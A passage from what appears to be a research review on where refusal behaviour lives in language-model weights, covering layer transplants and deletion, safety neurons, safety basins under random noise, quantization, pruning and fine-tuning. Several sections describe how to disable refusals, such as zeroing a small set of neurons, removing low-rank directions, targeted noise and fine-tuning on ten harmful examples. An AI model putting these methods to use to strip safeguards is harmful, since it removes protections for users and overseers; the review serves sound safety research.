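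This evidence is weaker than it sounds because the margins were tiny. In the RealSafe pair, copying layers 8 to 11 alone produced 7 refusals out of 30 on TwinPrompt and 10 on AdvBench, in each case one more than the next best block. In the Llama pair it produced 2 and 1, again ahead by one. On SGXSTest, five of the seven RealSafe blocks tied for the most refusals at 3 and all eight Llama blocks tied at 0, so the tie-break decided the winner in both pairs.

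Such counts can vary between tests of the same model, so a lead of one refusal means little. In the same paper, the researchers took the three search orders for the RealSafe pair and tested the hybrids on 30 prompts from OR-Bench, a collection of harmless requests that tend to provoke refusals. All three orders end with the same model, a hybrid containing all seven blocks, but its counts of over-refusals were 3, 3 and 6. The difference probably arises because the models choose their words with some randomness (the sampling temperature was 0.6).

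The agreement between searches is still some evidence, but it is more like two observations than six. The three searches for each pair begin by comparing the same single-block hybrids, so a block that is slightly better overall would tend to win all three. The result is more credible because layers 8 to 11 lie inside the band of 6 to 12 that scaling identified in Llama-3-8B, which has the same layer structure as Llama-3.1-8B.

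The test with 100 prompts suggests a modest concentration. The seven blocks, copied one at a time, produced between 50 and 60 refusals in total. Layers 8 to 11 accounted for 13 of them, about a quarter of the total from a seventh of the MLP weights. Layers 20 to 23 produced 11, and the standard error of each count is about 3, so the order of the two could easily reverse. The first half of the network, which contains layers 8 to 11, recovered 24 refusals, and the second half recovered 44. If most of the refusal were in layers 8 to 11, the first half should have recovered more than the second.

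The lowest counts may also be partly noise. The researchers selected prompts that the base model had answered, but with random sampling it might refuse some of them on another attempt, so a hybrid could score a few refusals even if the copied weights did nothing. If much of each count came from this source, it would be unsurprising that the first, middle and last five layers each had a count of 8. A repeat run of the unmodified base model would show how many refusals to expect by chance, but the tables do not include one. Subtracting that number would make layers 8 to 11 and layers 20 to 23 stand out more from the weak blocks.

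The Llama pair gave different results. Copying the first half of the network recovered 18, 2 and 10 refusals on the three sets of 30 prompts, while copying the second half recovered 0, 2 and 0. No band of five layers recovered more than one refusal. In this pair, transferable refusal clearly depends more on the first 16 layers than on the later ones, but no small group of them is enough.

Zong and colleagues also examined layers within the block in the RealSafe pair and singled out layer 8, which produced the most refusals of any single layer on each set of prompts. The counts for combinations of layers are too erratic to support detailed conclusions. Layers 8 and 10 together produced 7 refusals on TwinPrompt, as many as the whole block, but 0 on SGXSTest, where layer 8 alone produced 5. On AdvBench they produced 3, half as many as layer 8 alone. Interactions between layers could explain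 this, but so could random variation in small counts.

The evidence is better for interaction between blocks farther apart. On the 100 harmful prompts, the search picked layers 16 to 19 second, although they had produced at most 7 refusals on their own. Together with layers 8 to 11 they produced 29, while the separate counts add up to at most 20. The total then rose to 42, 52, 54 and 64 with each further block, and fell to 61 when the search added layers 0 to 3 last. A threshold for refusal, as in the toy model with 32 layers, could explain the early gains, because two blocks that are each too weak to produce a refusal on a given prompt can produce one together.

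The paper also emphasizes that adding an aligned block can reduce refusal, which happened in five of the six searches on the smaller sets. A simple threshold would not produce such reductions, because every aligned block would push towards refusal. They might arise if an aligned layer writes its result in a form that only other aligned layers can use. But the drop from 64 to 61 is well within the noise, and most of the others are small too. The sharpest was in the Llama pair on SGXSTest, where adding layers 20 to 23 to six other blocks halved the count from 8 to 4. On TwinPrompt, adding the same layers last raised it from 12 to 21. If these changes are real, a block's value depends on the prompts and on which other blocks are already in place, so a single ranking of blocks by importance would be misleading.

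### Deleting layers and editing single ones

Experiments that delete layers point to an earlier part of the network. In *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via Layer-specific Editing*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024) removed runs of consecutive layers from Llama-2-7B, Llama-2-13B, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, always keeping layer 0 and at least half of the network. For each of 100 harmful prompts, they looked for runs whose removal made the model answer harmfully, then counted how often each layer appeared in such a run. The highest counts went to layers 4 to 6 in Llama-2-7B and layers 2 to 6 in Mistral-7B. They concluded that almost none of the later layers help defend against harmful requests.

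The counting procedure may favor early layers because the search begins at layer 1 and, according to the paper's text, stops once it finds a harmful answer. The pseudocode, however, goes on to test every run of layers. The listed examples also include successful removals of later layers, such as 7 to 11 in Llama-2-7B, 6 to 12 in Llama-2-13B and 10 to 14 in Mistral-7B. Layers 7 to 11 lie entirely within the band that scaling identified in Llama-2-7B.

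Deleting layers also damages a model in ways unrelated to refusal, and deleting slightly more sometimes turned a harmful answer into an incoherent one. When asked for a racist joke, Llama-2-7B complied without layers 3 to 5 but wrote nonsense without layers 3 to 6. GPT-4 judged the answers, and some of its verdicts seem too quick to call an answer harmful. For example, one answer it labeled harmful responded to a question about siphoning gas by telling the user to find a gas station and fill up a tank.

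The same group then tried adding refusals to Mistral-7B by editing chosen layers. Their method, layer-specific editing, applies the logit lens to layers 29 to 31 and adjusts the weights of the chosen layers until the resulting tokens favor a refusal. They tested the edited models with four jailbreak methods.

| Layers edited in Mistral-7B | PAIR | AutoDAN | GPTFuzzer | DeepInception | MT-Bench (helpfulness) |
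|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 7.26 |
| 4 | 12.3% | 17.7% | 13.3% | 39.9% | 6.94 |
| 13 | 19.0% | 24.8% | 15.0% | 43.0% | 7.13 |
| 26 | 78.4% | 78.8% | 93.6% | 96.2% | 7.04 |
| 2–9 | 5.0% | 6.5% | 9.4% | 13.4% | 6.64 |
| 2–6 and 13–15 | 8.1% | 11.2% | 13.4% | 13.1% | 7.08 |

When single layers were edited, layer 13, about 40 percent of the way through the network, worked almost as well as layer 4 and reduced helpfulness less. Only layer 26 failed, but the test put it at a disadvantage because an edit there has just a few layers in which to change the output at layers 29 to 31. Zhao, Li and colleagues nevertheless read these results as confirmation that early layers are crucial. The best compromise combined early and middle layers.

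Unlike deletion, editing shows where a change to the weights can add refusals, which need not be where the existing ones come from. Targeting the identified safety layers was not enough on its own. When the researchers fine-tuned only those layers with LoRA, which trains small added matrices, resistance improved substantially against only one of the jailbreak methods. They suggest that editing works better because it targets the output of several layers instead of only the final one.

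### Safety neurons and sparse sets of weights

Other researchers have searched for units much smaller than a layer. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron*, define a neuron as one row or column of a weight matrix. They estimate a neuron's importance for a prompt x from how much the activations change when they set the neuron to zero:

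importance = ‖h₋ₙ(x) − h(x)‖,

where h(x) is the normal activation and h₋ₙ(x) the activation without the neuron. A safety neuron is one whose importance exceeds a fixed threshold for every harmful prompt in a collection.

Setting about 0.5 percent of neurons to zero removed most refusals. The attack success rate, averaged over three sets of harmful prompts, rose from 4.2 to 87.2 percent in Llama-2-7B-Chat, from 19.0 to 82.8 percent in Llama-3-8B and from 36.7 to 86.5 percent in Mistral-7B. Setting the same number of randomly chosen neurons to zero had little effect. The researchers detected refusals by counting keywords, so incoherent answers could inflate these figures. But the models were probably still coherent, because they kept most of their accuracy on grade-school mathematics, which requires them to write out a solution.

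The researchers removed the safety neurons from more and more layers, starting at the front of the network. Refusal broke down almost completely once they had covered the first 10 layers of Llama-2-7B-Chat and Mistral-7B, and the first 16 of Llama-3-8B. They conclude that the first several layers handle safety together. However, we can't separate the effect of early layers from that of middle ones using these results, because the first 16 layers of Llama-3-8B include all the safety layers found in that model in the scaling experiment. Starting from the back was more informative. Refusal then broke down only after nearly all the safety neurons had been removed, so those in the early layers seem able to sustain it without the rest.

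The detection method used only harmful prompts, so the label "safety neuron" is doubtful. A neuron that matters for every English sentence would also pass the test. The researchers ran the same detection on Wikipedia text to identify general-purpose neurons, and too few safety neurons fell outside that group for a training method that relied on the distinction to work fully. They also found that the safety neurons of any two of five languages usually overlapped by less than 30 percent. They infer that safety does not transfer between languages, but the overlap would also be low if many of the neurons help process a particular language.

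In Llama-2-7B-Chat, 77 percent of the safety neurons were in attention, although the attention parts have fewer than half as many weights as the MLP parts. The apparent contradiction with the transplant results may come partly from how the fast version of the method measures importance. It computes the change in the output vector for an MLP neuron, but the change in the attention pattern (how much weight each token gives to the others) for an attention neuron. The method applies one threshold to both quantities, so the 77 percent depends partly on how large each tends to be. An earlier search for safety neurons, *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024), cannot resolve the contradiction because, according to Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, it covered only the MLP parts.

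Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, tried to deal with general-purpose weights directly. They scored each weight in the chat versions of Llama-2 7B and 13B twice, once on refusals of harmful requests and once on ordinary instructions. One of their scores is

importance of weight w = |w × ∂L/∂w|,

averaged over examples, where L measures how improbable the model finds the recorded response. The product approximates how much L would change if they set w to zero. They then took the weights with the highest scores for refusal and discarded those that also scored high for ordinary instructions.

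What remained was about 3 percent of the weights. Removing them raised the attack success rate from 0 to over 90 percent while performance on six general tasks fell only mildly. A second method worked with directions in each matrix's output instead of individual weights. If Πₛ projects onto the output directions most important for refusals and Πᵤ onto those most important for ordinary instructions, the researchers subtract

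ΔW = (I − Πᵤ) Πₛ W

from the matrix W. This removes the part of W that serves refusals and is perpendicular to what ordinary instructions need. It took about 2.5 percent of the available directions (or ranks) to get a similar result.

In Llama-2-7B, 3 percent of the weights is about as many as one of its 32 layers contains, but these weights do not form a layer. Wei and colleagues ranked weights within each row of each matrix, so their procedure draws candidates from every row in the network and tends to select weights at all depths. Their result shows that refusal can depend on a small share of the weights, but it provides little evidence about where those weights are. It is equally compatible with a band of safety layers in the middle and a thin scattering from the first layer to the last.

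### Early or middle, attention or MLP

The results disagree less about depth than the labels "early" and "middle" suggest. In Llama-2-7B, deletion points to layers 4 to 6, scaling to layers 6 to 14, and the removal of safety neurons to the first 10 layers. Editing Mistral-7B works at layers 4 and 13 but hardly at all at layer 26. In the Llama-3.1 pair, the first half of the network transfers far more refusal than the second. The RealSafe pair is the exception, as more refusal is recovered from the second half. This pair differs from the others in architecture and safety training, and it consists of reasoning models, so we can't tell from these results which difference is responsible.

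Within the first half, the choice of intervention probably matters most. Suppose layer 5 helps to recognize harmful requests, which the base model can already do, and safety training teaches layer 10 to turn that recognition into a refusal. Deleting layer 5 then ends refusal because layer 10 no longer receives the signal. Copying layer 5 into the base model changes nothing because the base model already has an equivalent. Copying layer 10 makes the base model refuse, and amplifying it makes the aligned model refuse more. Deletion would therefore point to an earlier layer than transplanting or scaling, even if all three experiments used the same model and measured refusal perfectly. This account is plausible because classifiers could separate harmful from harmless requests in the early layers of base models.

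The same reasoning could reconcile the results on attention and MLP weights. Only attention can carry information from the request to the position where the answer begins, so a model that loses the relevant attention weights cannot base a refusal on the request. But the base model needs those weights to answer any question, and safety training may barely change them. Attention could then be essential to refusal while most of what safety training added is in the MLP weights. Zong and colleagues report some support for this from Wei and colleagues, who found safety and general ability easier to tell apart in MLP layers than in attention layers.

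The source of the instruction to refuse may also matter. Mistral-7B and Vicuna often answered plainly harmful requests, so Zhao, Li and colleagues added a system message (general instructions placed before the request) telling them to avoid harmful content. Some of the refusals in their deletion experiment therefore depended on that message. *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) suggests that the MLP parts control the refusal a model learned in training, while the attention parts control refusal prompted by the system message. If this also holds in models that are not mixtures of experts, experiments with and without a safety message will tend to point to different weights.

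In mixture-of-experts models, refusal could also be concentrated in a few of the MLP subnetworks, called experts. One way to look for "safety experts" is to check which experts receive harmful prompts most often. In the 2026 study, however, steering changed refusal most effectively in other experts. The researchers suggest that the experts identified by routing detect harmful prompts, while a different group produces the refusals.

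## Adding random noise to all the weights

To test whether refusal sits in a basin, a region of weights where it stays stable, researchers add random noise to every layer at once and count refusals at increasing distances from the original weights. In chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, refusal of plainly harmful requests survives a good deal of noise and then disappears abruptly. Mathematics, coding and general knowledge follow much the same pattern, so it probably has less to do with safety training than its discoverers thought. The size of the stable region also depends on the prompts, and less noise is enough to change the response to requests that a model only narrowly refuses.

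### Mapping the basin

Peng and colleagues start from the weights θ of a chat model and plot

f(α) = S(θ + αd),

where S is the attack success rate and d is a random direction, scaled as before to the length of each layer's weights. At α = 0.5, every layer has therefore moved by half its own length. A typical weight changes by about half the size of a typical weight in its layer, which is enough to reverse the sign of many of the smaller ones. The layer still resembles the original, though, because a random direction is almost perpendicular to the existing weights. The cosine similarity between old and new weights is 1/√(1 + 0.5²), or about 0.89.

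The researchers divided each axis from −0.5 to 0.5 into 20 steps of 0.05. At each point they gave the model 80 harmful requests from AdvBench, generated its replies deterministically, and counted refusals by keyword. They mapped Llama-2-7B-chat, Llama-3-8B-instruct, Mistral-7B-instruct-v0.2 and Vicuna-7B-v1.5.

In all four models, the attack success rate stays near its original level for some distance on both sides of zero and then jumps. Peng's group compare the edge to a step function, and maps along two random directions show the same flat floor and steep sides. The measurements are too coarse to show exactly how flat or steep the basin is, because the true rate could still plausibly be almost 4 percent when none of 80 attacks succeeds, and any rise that takes less than 0.05 looks vertical. The basin also appeared when Llama Guard 2 replaced keyword counting as the judge, and on a second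 collection of prompts covering 11 uses that Meta's and OpenAI's policies prohibit.

Some slightly perturbed copies of Llama-2 resisted jailbreak prompts better than the original model did. Of the six prompts in a public benchmark that had worked against Llama-2, four worked on the original in this experiment, and fewer worked on some of the copies. Attackers had tuned these prompts against the original model, which is probably why noise spoiled a few. But tuning doesn't explain why Vicuna without its system prompt also refused plain harmful requests less often than some of its perturbed copies did. Small perturbations leave the refusal rate nearly unchanged only for requests that the original model already refuses almost every time.

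*AsFT* (2025) formally defines the basin as the set of points (α, β), within chosen limits, where S(θ + αd₁ + βd₂) is at or below a threshold. The directions d₁ and d₂ are random and span the plane in which the basin is measured. When the basin's edge is steep, the choice of threshold matters little, and the choice of prompts probably matters much more.

### What VISAGE measures

Peng's group summarize each map in a single score, VISAGE, which they intended as a forecast of how well refusal would survive fine-tuning. For one random direction,

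VISAGE = E[S_max − S(α)], subject to S(α) < S_max,

where α is uniform between −0.5 and 0.5 and S_max is the worst possible attack success rate, 100. They average the score over three random directions, after a test with eight showed that three came close enough to the final average.

Suppose a basin has an attack success rate of s inside, a half-width of w, and a rate of 100 outside. Averaged over every point, the score would be

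(100 − s) × w / 0.5.

A score of 80 could come from a basin with a half-width of 0.4 and no successful attacks, or from one that spans the whole range but in which 20 percent of attacks succeed. The score combines depth and width, so we can't recover either from it.

The condition S < S_max makes this worse. Read literally, it drops every point where all attacks succeed, so the score for this idealized basin becomes 100 − s, whatever the width. Width then affects the score only through points where nearly all, but not all, attacks succeed. For a basin with s = 0 and w = 0.25, the score is 100 if the attack success rate outside the basin is exactly 100. If one of the 80 answers at each outside point contains a refusal phrase, the rate there is 98.75, those points count in the average again, and the score falls to about 51.

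The published numbers suggest that the researchers did drop these points. In the direction where they checked fluency, Llama-2-7B-chat stopped writing coherently when |α| exceeded 0.4, which happens in a fifth of the range. If every answer in that fifth counted as a successful attack, an average over all points could not exceed 80, but the model's VISAGE is 85.32. The researchers also describe VISAGE as an average depth and leave width, a separate measure, for future work. A high score is therefore weak evidence of a wide basin.

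The score also changes with the system prompt, even though the weights stay the same.

| Model | Default prompt | Llama-2's prompt | Roleplay prompt | No system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 85.32 | 85.32 | 86.56 | 80.68 |
| Llama-3-8B-instruct | none exists | 90.40 | 78.40 | 81.10 |
| Mistral-7B-instruct-v0.1 | 74.11 | 85.66 | 52.65 | 20.78 |
| Mistral-7B-instruct-v0.2 | 82.04 | 73.69 | 75.54 | 64.90 |
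| Vicuna-7B-v1.3 | 82.03 | 80.18 | 77.13 | 56.13 |
| Vicuna-7B-v1.5 | 77.37 | 81.62 | 81.61 | 73.56 |

Removing the default prompt lowered the score of every model that had one. Mistral-7B-v0.1 fell from 74.11 to 20.78, which means that about 79 percent of attacks succeeded, averaged over the points counted. Without its prompt, the model probably answers many harmful requests even with no noise added, so its basin may have become shallow rather than narrow. Either way, the basin depends on both the weights and the prompt.

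Peng's group also conclude that Llama-2's system prompt, which tells the model to avoid harmful content, makes all the models safer, but in their own results the prompt lowered Mistral-7B-v0.2's score from 82.04 to 73.69 and Vicuna-7B-v1.3's slightly. Small differences may also mean little, because Vicuna-7B-v1.5 scores 77.37 in this comparison but 73.26 elsewhere in the paper, apparently with the same prompt.

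### Other abilities and larger models

Chen and colleagues extended the experiment to four abilities in chat versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-8B. They tested safety on AdvBench, mathematics on GSM8K, coding on HumanEval and general knowledge on MMLU. They added noise of the same standard deviation to every weight rather than rescaling it for each layer, so matrices with small weights received relatively more noise. Distances in the two papers are therefore not directly comparable.

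Every ability tested had a basin. In Qwen2.5-7B, the safety score stayed at 1 up to a noise level of 0.001, and the scores for mathematics and general knowledge did not change up to 0.0015. The coding score fell slowly at first, from 0.88 without noise to 0.80 at 0.003, then faster, to 0.54 at 0.0045 and 0 at 0.006. In Llama and Qwen, the safety basin was about as wide as the one for general knowledge, and the coding basin was narrower. In Mistral, the safety basin was much narrower than the one for general knowledge.

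The researchers rescale each curve to run from 0 to 1, which makes the abilities look more alike in the plots than they are. A drop from 0.76 to chance on a multiple-choice test looks as large as a drop from perfect refusal to none.

Larger models tend to have wider basins. Among six Qwen2.5 models, the smallest (0.5 billion parameters) had a smooth curve with no clear basin. The basins were distinct at 7 billion parameters and nearly twice as wide at 32 billion. Doubling the strength of the noise and adding it to more than four times as many weights moves a model more than four times as far in total. Peng's group found a wider safety basin in Llama-2-13B than in the 7B version. Chen's group saw basins in three vision-language models with 7 to 11 billion parameters, where the basins for safety and difficult visual reasoning were narrower than those for reading text in images. Neither group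 added noise to all the weights of a model larger than 32 billion parameters, so we can only extrapolate to the largest models of 2026.

A handful of random directions might not represent a space with billions of dimensions. To address this, Chen and colleagues treat each direction as a trial that succeeds if the score along it is exactly unchanged. They then use the Clopper–Pearson bound, the lowest success rate compatible with the observed successes at a chosen confidence level. This bound doesn't depend on the number of dimensions. For example, if the score stayed unchanged along 51 out of 51 random directions, we could say with 99 percent confidence that it would stay unchanged along more than 90 percent of all directions.

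For Qwen2.5-7B on AdvBench, the paper reports with 99 percent confidence that over 90 percent of directions form such a strict basin at a noise level of σ = 0.01, and over 65 percent at σ = 0.02. The percentages are plausible, but the radius is doubtful. In the raw scores, safety is perfectly constant only up to 0.001, and coding has already collapsed at 0.006. The paper also gives the same basin size as 0.003 in one place and 0.03 in another. Some of these scales are probably wrong or in different units. The test also cannot detect directions that random draws would almost never hit, including those that training finds.

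### Is the basin peculiar to safety?

Peng's group had reached the opposite conclusion about other abilities. They tested Llama-2-7B-chat on three MMLU subjects along one random direction and found gradual changes instead of a floor and an edge. The shape also varied by subject, with abstract algebra scores peaking at α = 0.2 and US foreign policy scores slightly higher at 0.15 than at zero. They inferred that the basin shape is unique to safety. But there is no reason to expect a random direction to improve a model's algebra, so the peak is more likely chance than a feature of the landscape. One model, one direction and three subjects are also very little evidence for such a general claim.

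Chen and colleagues attribute the disagreement to scoring. They say Peng's capability tests use likelihood, the probability a model gives to the correct answer, whereas their own tests mark each answer right or wrong. When they plotted a likelihood-based score for Qwen2.5-7B, the basin disappeared and the curve was smooth. This can't be the whole explanation if Peng's group scored MMLU by accuracy, as is usual, because a model that picks the likeliest of four options is still marked right or wrong.

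*The Vulnerability Window* (2026) describes how smooth changes in likelihood can produce a flat score. It studies reward models, which judge which of two answers is better, after quantization (rounding the weights to fewer bits). Let m be the original margin between the two answers. If rounding adds Gaussian error with standard deviation σ to this margin, the decision flips with probability

Φ(−|m| / σ),

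where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A margin of three standard deviations flips about once in 700 cases, and a margin of one flips about once in six. Across 30 combinations of model and rounding method, at least 88.9 percent of the flips occurred where the margin was below two standard deviations.

The same reasoning should apply to the margin between refusing and complying. Noise shifts every margin a little, but the attack success rate stays flat as long as nearly all the margins are much larger than the shifts. AdvBench requests are easy by this standard, because the unperturbed models refuse almost all of them. Chen's group see a similar pattern in other abilities, with wider basins for MMLU than for GPQA, a harder test. On jailbreak prompts, where margins are presumably small, the floor in Peng's maps is no longer flat. The disagreement therefore seems to come more from how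 difficult the tests are than from a difference between safety and capability. A fair comparison would match prompts on how confidently the original model refuses or answers them.

This account explains why the attack success rate stays low inside the basin better than it explains why the rate rises at the edge. Errors that are equally likely to help or hurt can flip at most about half of the decisions, however large they get. For the attack success rate to approach 100%, the noise has to push nearly all the prompts the same way. It could do so by disabling refusal, or by damaging the model so badly that its output contains none of the keywords used to detect refusals.

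### Lost refusal or a broken model?

Peng's group argue that attacks succeed on the perturbed models because the models have lost refusal. They measured the perplexity of perturbed copies of Llama-2-7B-chat on 80 ordinary prompts. Perplexity, which is low when a model predicts text well, stayed low even where the attack success rate was high, and rose only beyond |α| = 0.4.

Their sample answers are more informative. At α = −0.25, the model wrote guidelines for creating viruses but also solved a word problem about a company's software spending. At α = 0.25, it refused the virus request but failed the word problem, answering that the question lacked information. These are single examples, but they suggest that refusal and arithmetic can fail separately, and that on at least one side of this basin there is a range of α where the model still works but no longer refuses.

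Chen's group give examples only from inside the basin. They asked Qwen2.5-7B for a plan to hack a government database, then compared its answer with those of nine copies with random noise added at σ = 0.01. All refused, but in different words. One answer included an offer to explain how to protect data instead. The model always picked the most likely token, so the differences came entirely from the noise. Refusal survived noise large enough to change the text, which is a stronger result than identical answers would have been.

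At the edge of the safety basin, the evidence suggests that models lose safety for different reasons. In Llama-3.1 and Qwen2.5, safety and general knowledge collapse at about the same distance from the original weights, as we would expect if the noise breaks the model and the test counts nonsense as unsafe. In Mistral, safety collapses much earlier than general knowledge, so refusal is lost first. To tell which happens in a given model, researchers would have to count harmful answers only among coherent ones and plot the share of incoherent answers beside them.

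### Rounding errors compared with random noise

Companies and hobbyists often run models in 4-bit form, in which each weight takes one of 16 values within its group. This rounding incidentally tests the basin, because it changes almost every weight without targeting refusal. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) reports that, in models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, the sum of squared weights was 1.3 percent higher after 4-bit rounding and 1.2 percent higher after random noise of equal power. Independent noise of relative length α raises this sum by a fraction α², so the noise, and therefore the rounding, moves a model by an estimated α ≈ 0.11 on Peng's scale.

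Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, compared the rounding errors from 4-bit quantization with other weight changes of the same size in models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. If W is the original weights and E the rounding error, the 4-bit model has the weights W + E. Kaya also built a model with the weights W − E, three models with the errors shuffled within small groups of weights, and three with Gaussian noise in place of the errors.

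One test gave the model 562 harmful requests, each with the first eight tokens of a compliant answer that the model had to continue. The other gave it 400 jailbreak prompts and let it write the whole answer. Neither test used plain harmful requests. Another language model judged whether each answer did what the prompt asked. The share of harmful or compliant answers shifted in two of the three models, each in a different test. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

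| Change to the weights | Qwen2.5-3B, forced start | Llama-3.2-3B, jailbreak prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Standard 4-bit rounding | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Mirror image of that error | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Average of six random changes | +0.4 | −1.1 |
| AWQ (a different 4-bit method) | +4.8 | +1.0 |
| Q4_K_M (a different 4-bit format) | −1.2 | +2.5 |

On average, random changes had almost no effect on compliance, as the claim about basins predicts, but individual copies varied. In Llama, they ranged from 7.3 points less compliant to 6.5 points more. *Bits or permutations?* reports similar variation on a different task, where two draws of noise left the 0.6-billion-parameter model with accuracies of 38.6 and 33.4 percent. This fits the absence of a clear basin in the smallest Qwen2.5 model.

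When Kaya scaled the real rounding error from −1 to 2 times its actual size, both models' compliance changed in a nearly straight line, with no flat region around zero. Half of the error lowered Llama's compliance by 5.8 points but barely changed the likelihood the model gave to ordinary text. The 4-bit Llama's refusal rate also rose by 5.7 points on harmless prompts written in the style of a jailbreak, so it had not become better at recognizing harm.

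Kaya concludes that the shifts depend on the specific rounding error and not only on its size. This is well supported, but it doesn't show that rounding errors affect refusal differently from random changes. In Llama, the effects of the six random changes have a standard deviation of about 5 points, so the real error's effect is less than two standard deviations from their average. Any fixed change to the weights may raise or lower refusal somewhat, and these effects cancel only when averaged over many changes.

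Kaya could see such tilts because of the prompts used. The unmodified Llama complied with 45 percent of the jailbreak prompts, so many of them were probably close to the boundary between refusal and compliance. Even 8-bit rounding, which hardly affects likelihood, changed the judge's label for 3 to 10 percent of the forced-start prompts without significantly changing the overall rate. The same tilt might not show up on requests that a model refuses by a wide margin.

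Results from other quantized models are just as mixed. Kaya cites an audit by Kadadekar (2026) in which some methods changed refusal by up to 57 points, while no Q4_K_M version changed it by more than 3. Knowing that a deployed model is 4-bit is therefore not enough to tell whether it refuses like the original.

### Noise in activations and missing weights

Some researchers report that noise weakens safeguards, which seems to contradict the idea of a safety basin. Kaya cites work by Shahani and colleagues (2025) in which adding noise to activations eroded safety alignment. *Aligned but Fragile* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that noise in the weights, noise in the activations and quantization could all raise the success rate of attacks on Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

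Adding noise to a matrix's weights also adds noise to the activations it produces. If a matrix W receives the vector h and we add independent Gaussian noise ε with standard deviation σ to its weights, the output becomes Wh + εh. The second term is also Gaussian, with standard deviation σ‖h‖ in each coordinate. A fixed change to the weights produces the same error whenever the matrix receives the same h, while experimenters can draw new activation noise at each step.

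Neither result refutes the basin, because a basin has an edge and strong enough noise should always cross it. To show that there is no flat floor, a study would need to find a loss of refusal at noise levels where Peng's or Chen's models still refuse. Liu and colleagues also use a measure that can rise inside the basin,

E[f(θ + ρv)] − f(θ),

where v is Gaussian noise, ρ its strength and f the training loss. Loss depends on probabilities, so it can increase smoothly while the model goes on refusing every prompt.

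Pruning, which removes weights to make a model cheaper to run, is a second accidental test of how changing the weights affects refusal. If a layer's weights follow a normal distribution, zeroing the 30 percent that are smallest in magnitude moves the layer by about 12 percent of the length of its weight vector. *Pruning for Protection* (2024) found that removing 10 to 30 percent of the weights made three chat models refuse more jailbreak prompts, while heavier pruning made them refuse fewer. The improvement was largest in Llama-2 Chat, where refusals rose by an average of 8.5 percent, and minimal in Mistral. The effect of light pruning resembles that of slight random noise on jailbreaks in Peng's maps.

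Other ways of pruning do more harm. *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs* (2025) reports that, at a pruning ratio of 0.3, an ordinary method that chooses what to remove while the model runs left Llama-2-7B-Chat accepting 35 percent of the prompts it should have refused. A version designed to protect refusal reduced this to 22 percent. *What Breaks and What Comes Back* (2026) reports that small models refused 66 to 97 percent of unsafe prompts before whole layers were removed and 29 to 51 percent afterward. Deleting a layer moves its weights by their full length, twice the largest step in Peng's maps, so this loss is compatible with a safety basin.

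### Noise in selected weights

Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models*, connect noise to the question of location. They give each weight θᵢ the score

|σ(θᵢ) × ∂S/∂θᵢ|,

where S is here the expected safety of the model's answers to harmful prompts, according to a judge model, and σ(θᵢ) estimates how much the weight is likely to vary. They then add Gaussian noise to the highest-scoring weights only, and compare the result with noise in the same number of randomly chosen weights.

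| Model | Attack success without noise | Noise in random 1% | Noise in top-scoring 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 15.3% | 15.6% | 59.1% |
| Llama-3-70B | 16.2% | 16.9% | 56.3% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 3.2% | 3.5% | 24.2% |

These results are from HarmBench, with GPT-4o as the judge. Adding noise to a random 1 percent of the weights is a mild test, because it moves a model only a tenth as far as equally strong noise in all of them. But adding noise to the same number of top-scoring weights badly weakens refusal.

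Noise in every weight includes noise in the critical 1 percent, so if noise there removes refusals, equally strong noise everywhere should usually remove them too. This is consistent with the basin if Qi and colleagues used noise strong enough to take the model past its edge, which is the most likely explanation. In that case, the experiment shows that much of the damage from noise may come through a small share of the weights, not that refusal is more fragile than Peng's maps suggest.

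In dense models, where every token passes through all the weights, those weights were mainly in the middle layers, especially in the matrices that determine what information attention copies from one position to another. This roughly agrees with the work on safety layers. In mixture-of-experts models such as Qwen3-30B-A3B, those weights were mainly in the MLPs of late layers.

Liu's group instead added noise to one layer at a time and measured how much the safety loss increased. The pattern across layers differed from that of SNIP, the weight-times-gradient score that Wei and colleagues had used to find weights important for refusal. The layers with the highest SNIP scores are therefore not necessarily the ones where random noise does the most damage.

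## Moving the weights by training

Training moves the weights in directions that change the model's answers, whereas random noise moves them without regard to behavior. Training on ten harmful examples is enough to make some models stop refusing, and the resulting weight changes can be thousands of times shorter than the random changes that refusal survives. It is less clear what makes a direction dangerous. One proposal is that dangerous directions are at right angles to the alignment direction, but this does little to distinguish them from harmless directions, almost all of which are at right angles to it too.

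### Ten harmful examples

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7B-chat on only ten harmful examples, and the safeguards of both models failed. GPT-3.5 Turbo's share of harmful answers rose from 1.8 to 88.8 percent. Fine-tuning on ordinary instruction data with no harmful content also weakened refusal, though less.

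Peng and colleagues trained all the weights of Llama-2-7B-chat and Vicuna-7B-v1.5 on harmful examples from the same collection. They kept each model's system prompt fixed, so a change of prompt cannot explain the results. The table gives the attack success rate on AdvBench.

| Training data | Llama-2-7B-chat | Vicuna-7B-v1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2% | 2.5% |
| 10 harmful examples | 85.2% | 89.2% |
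| 50 harmful examples | 90.2% | 94.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 95.4% | 96.7% |
| 100 harmful and 100 safe examples | 0.2% | 1.3% |

The first four rows use all 520 AdvBench requests. For the mixed data, Peng's group reports only one figure per model. Llama-2's 0.2 percent must be one request out of 520, because one request out of the smaller set of 80 would be 1.25 percent. Vicuna's 1.3 percent could be one out of 80 or seven out of 520.

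The first ten examples caused most of the loss of refusal. The researchers again counted refusals by keyword, which doesn't distinguish harmful answers from useless ones, but a few passes over ten fluent examples are unlikely to make a model incoherent.

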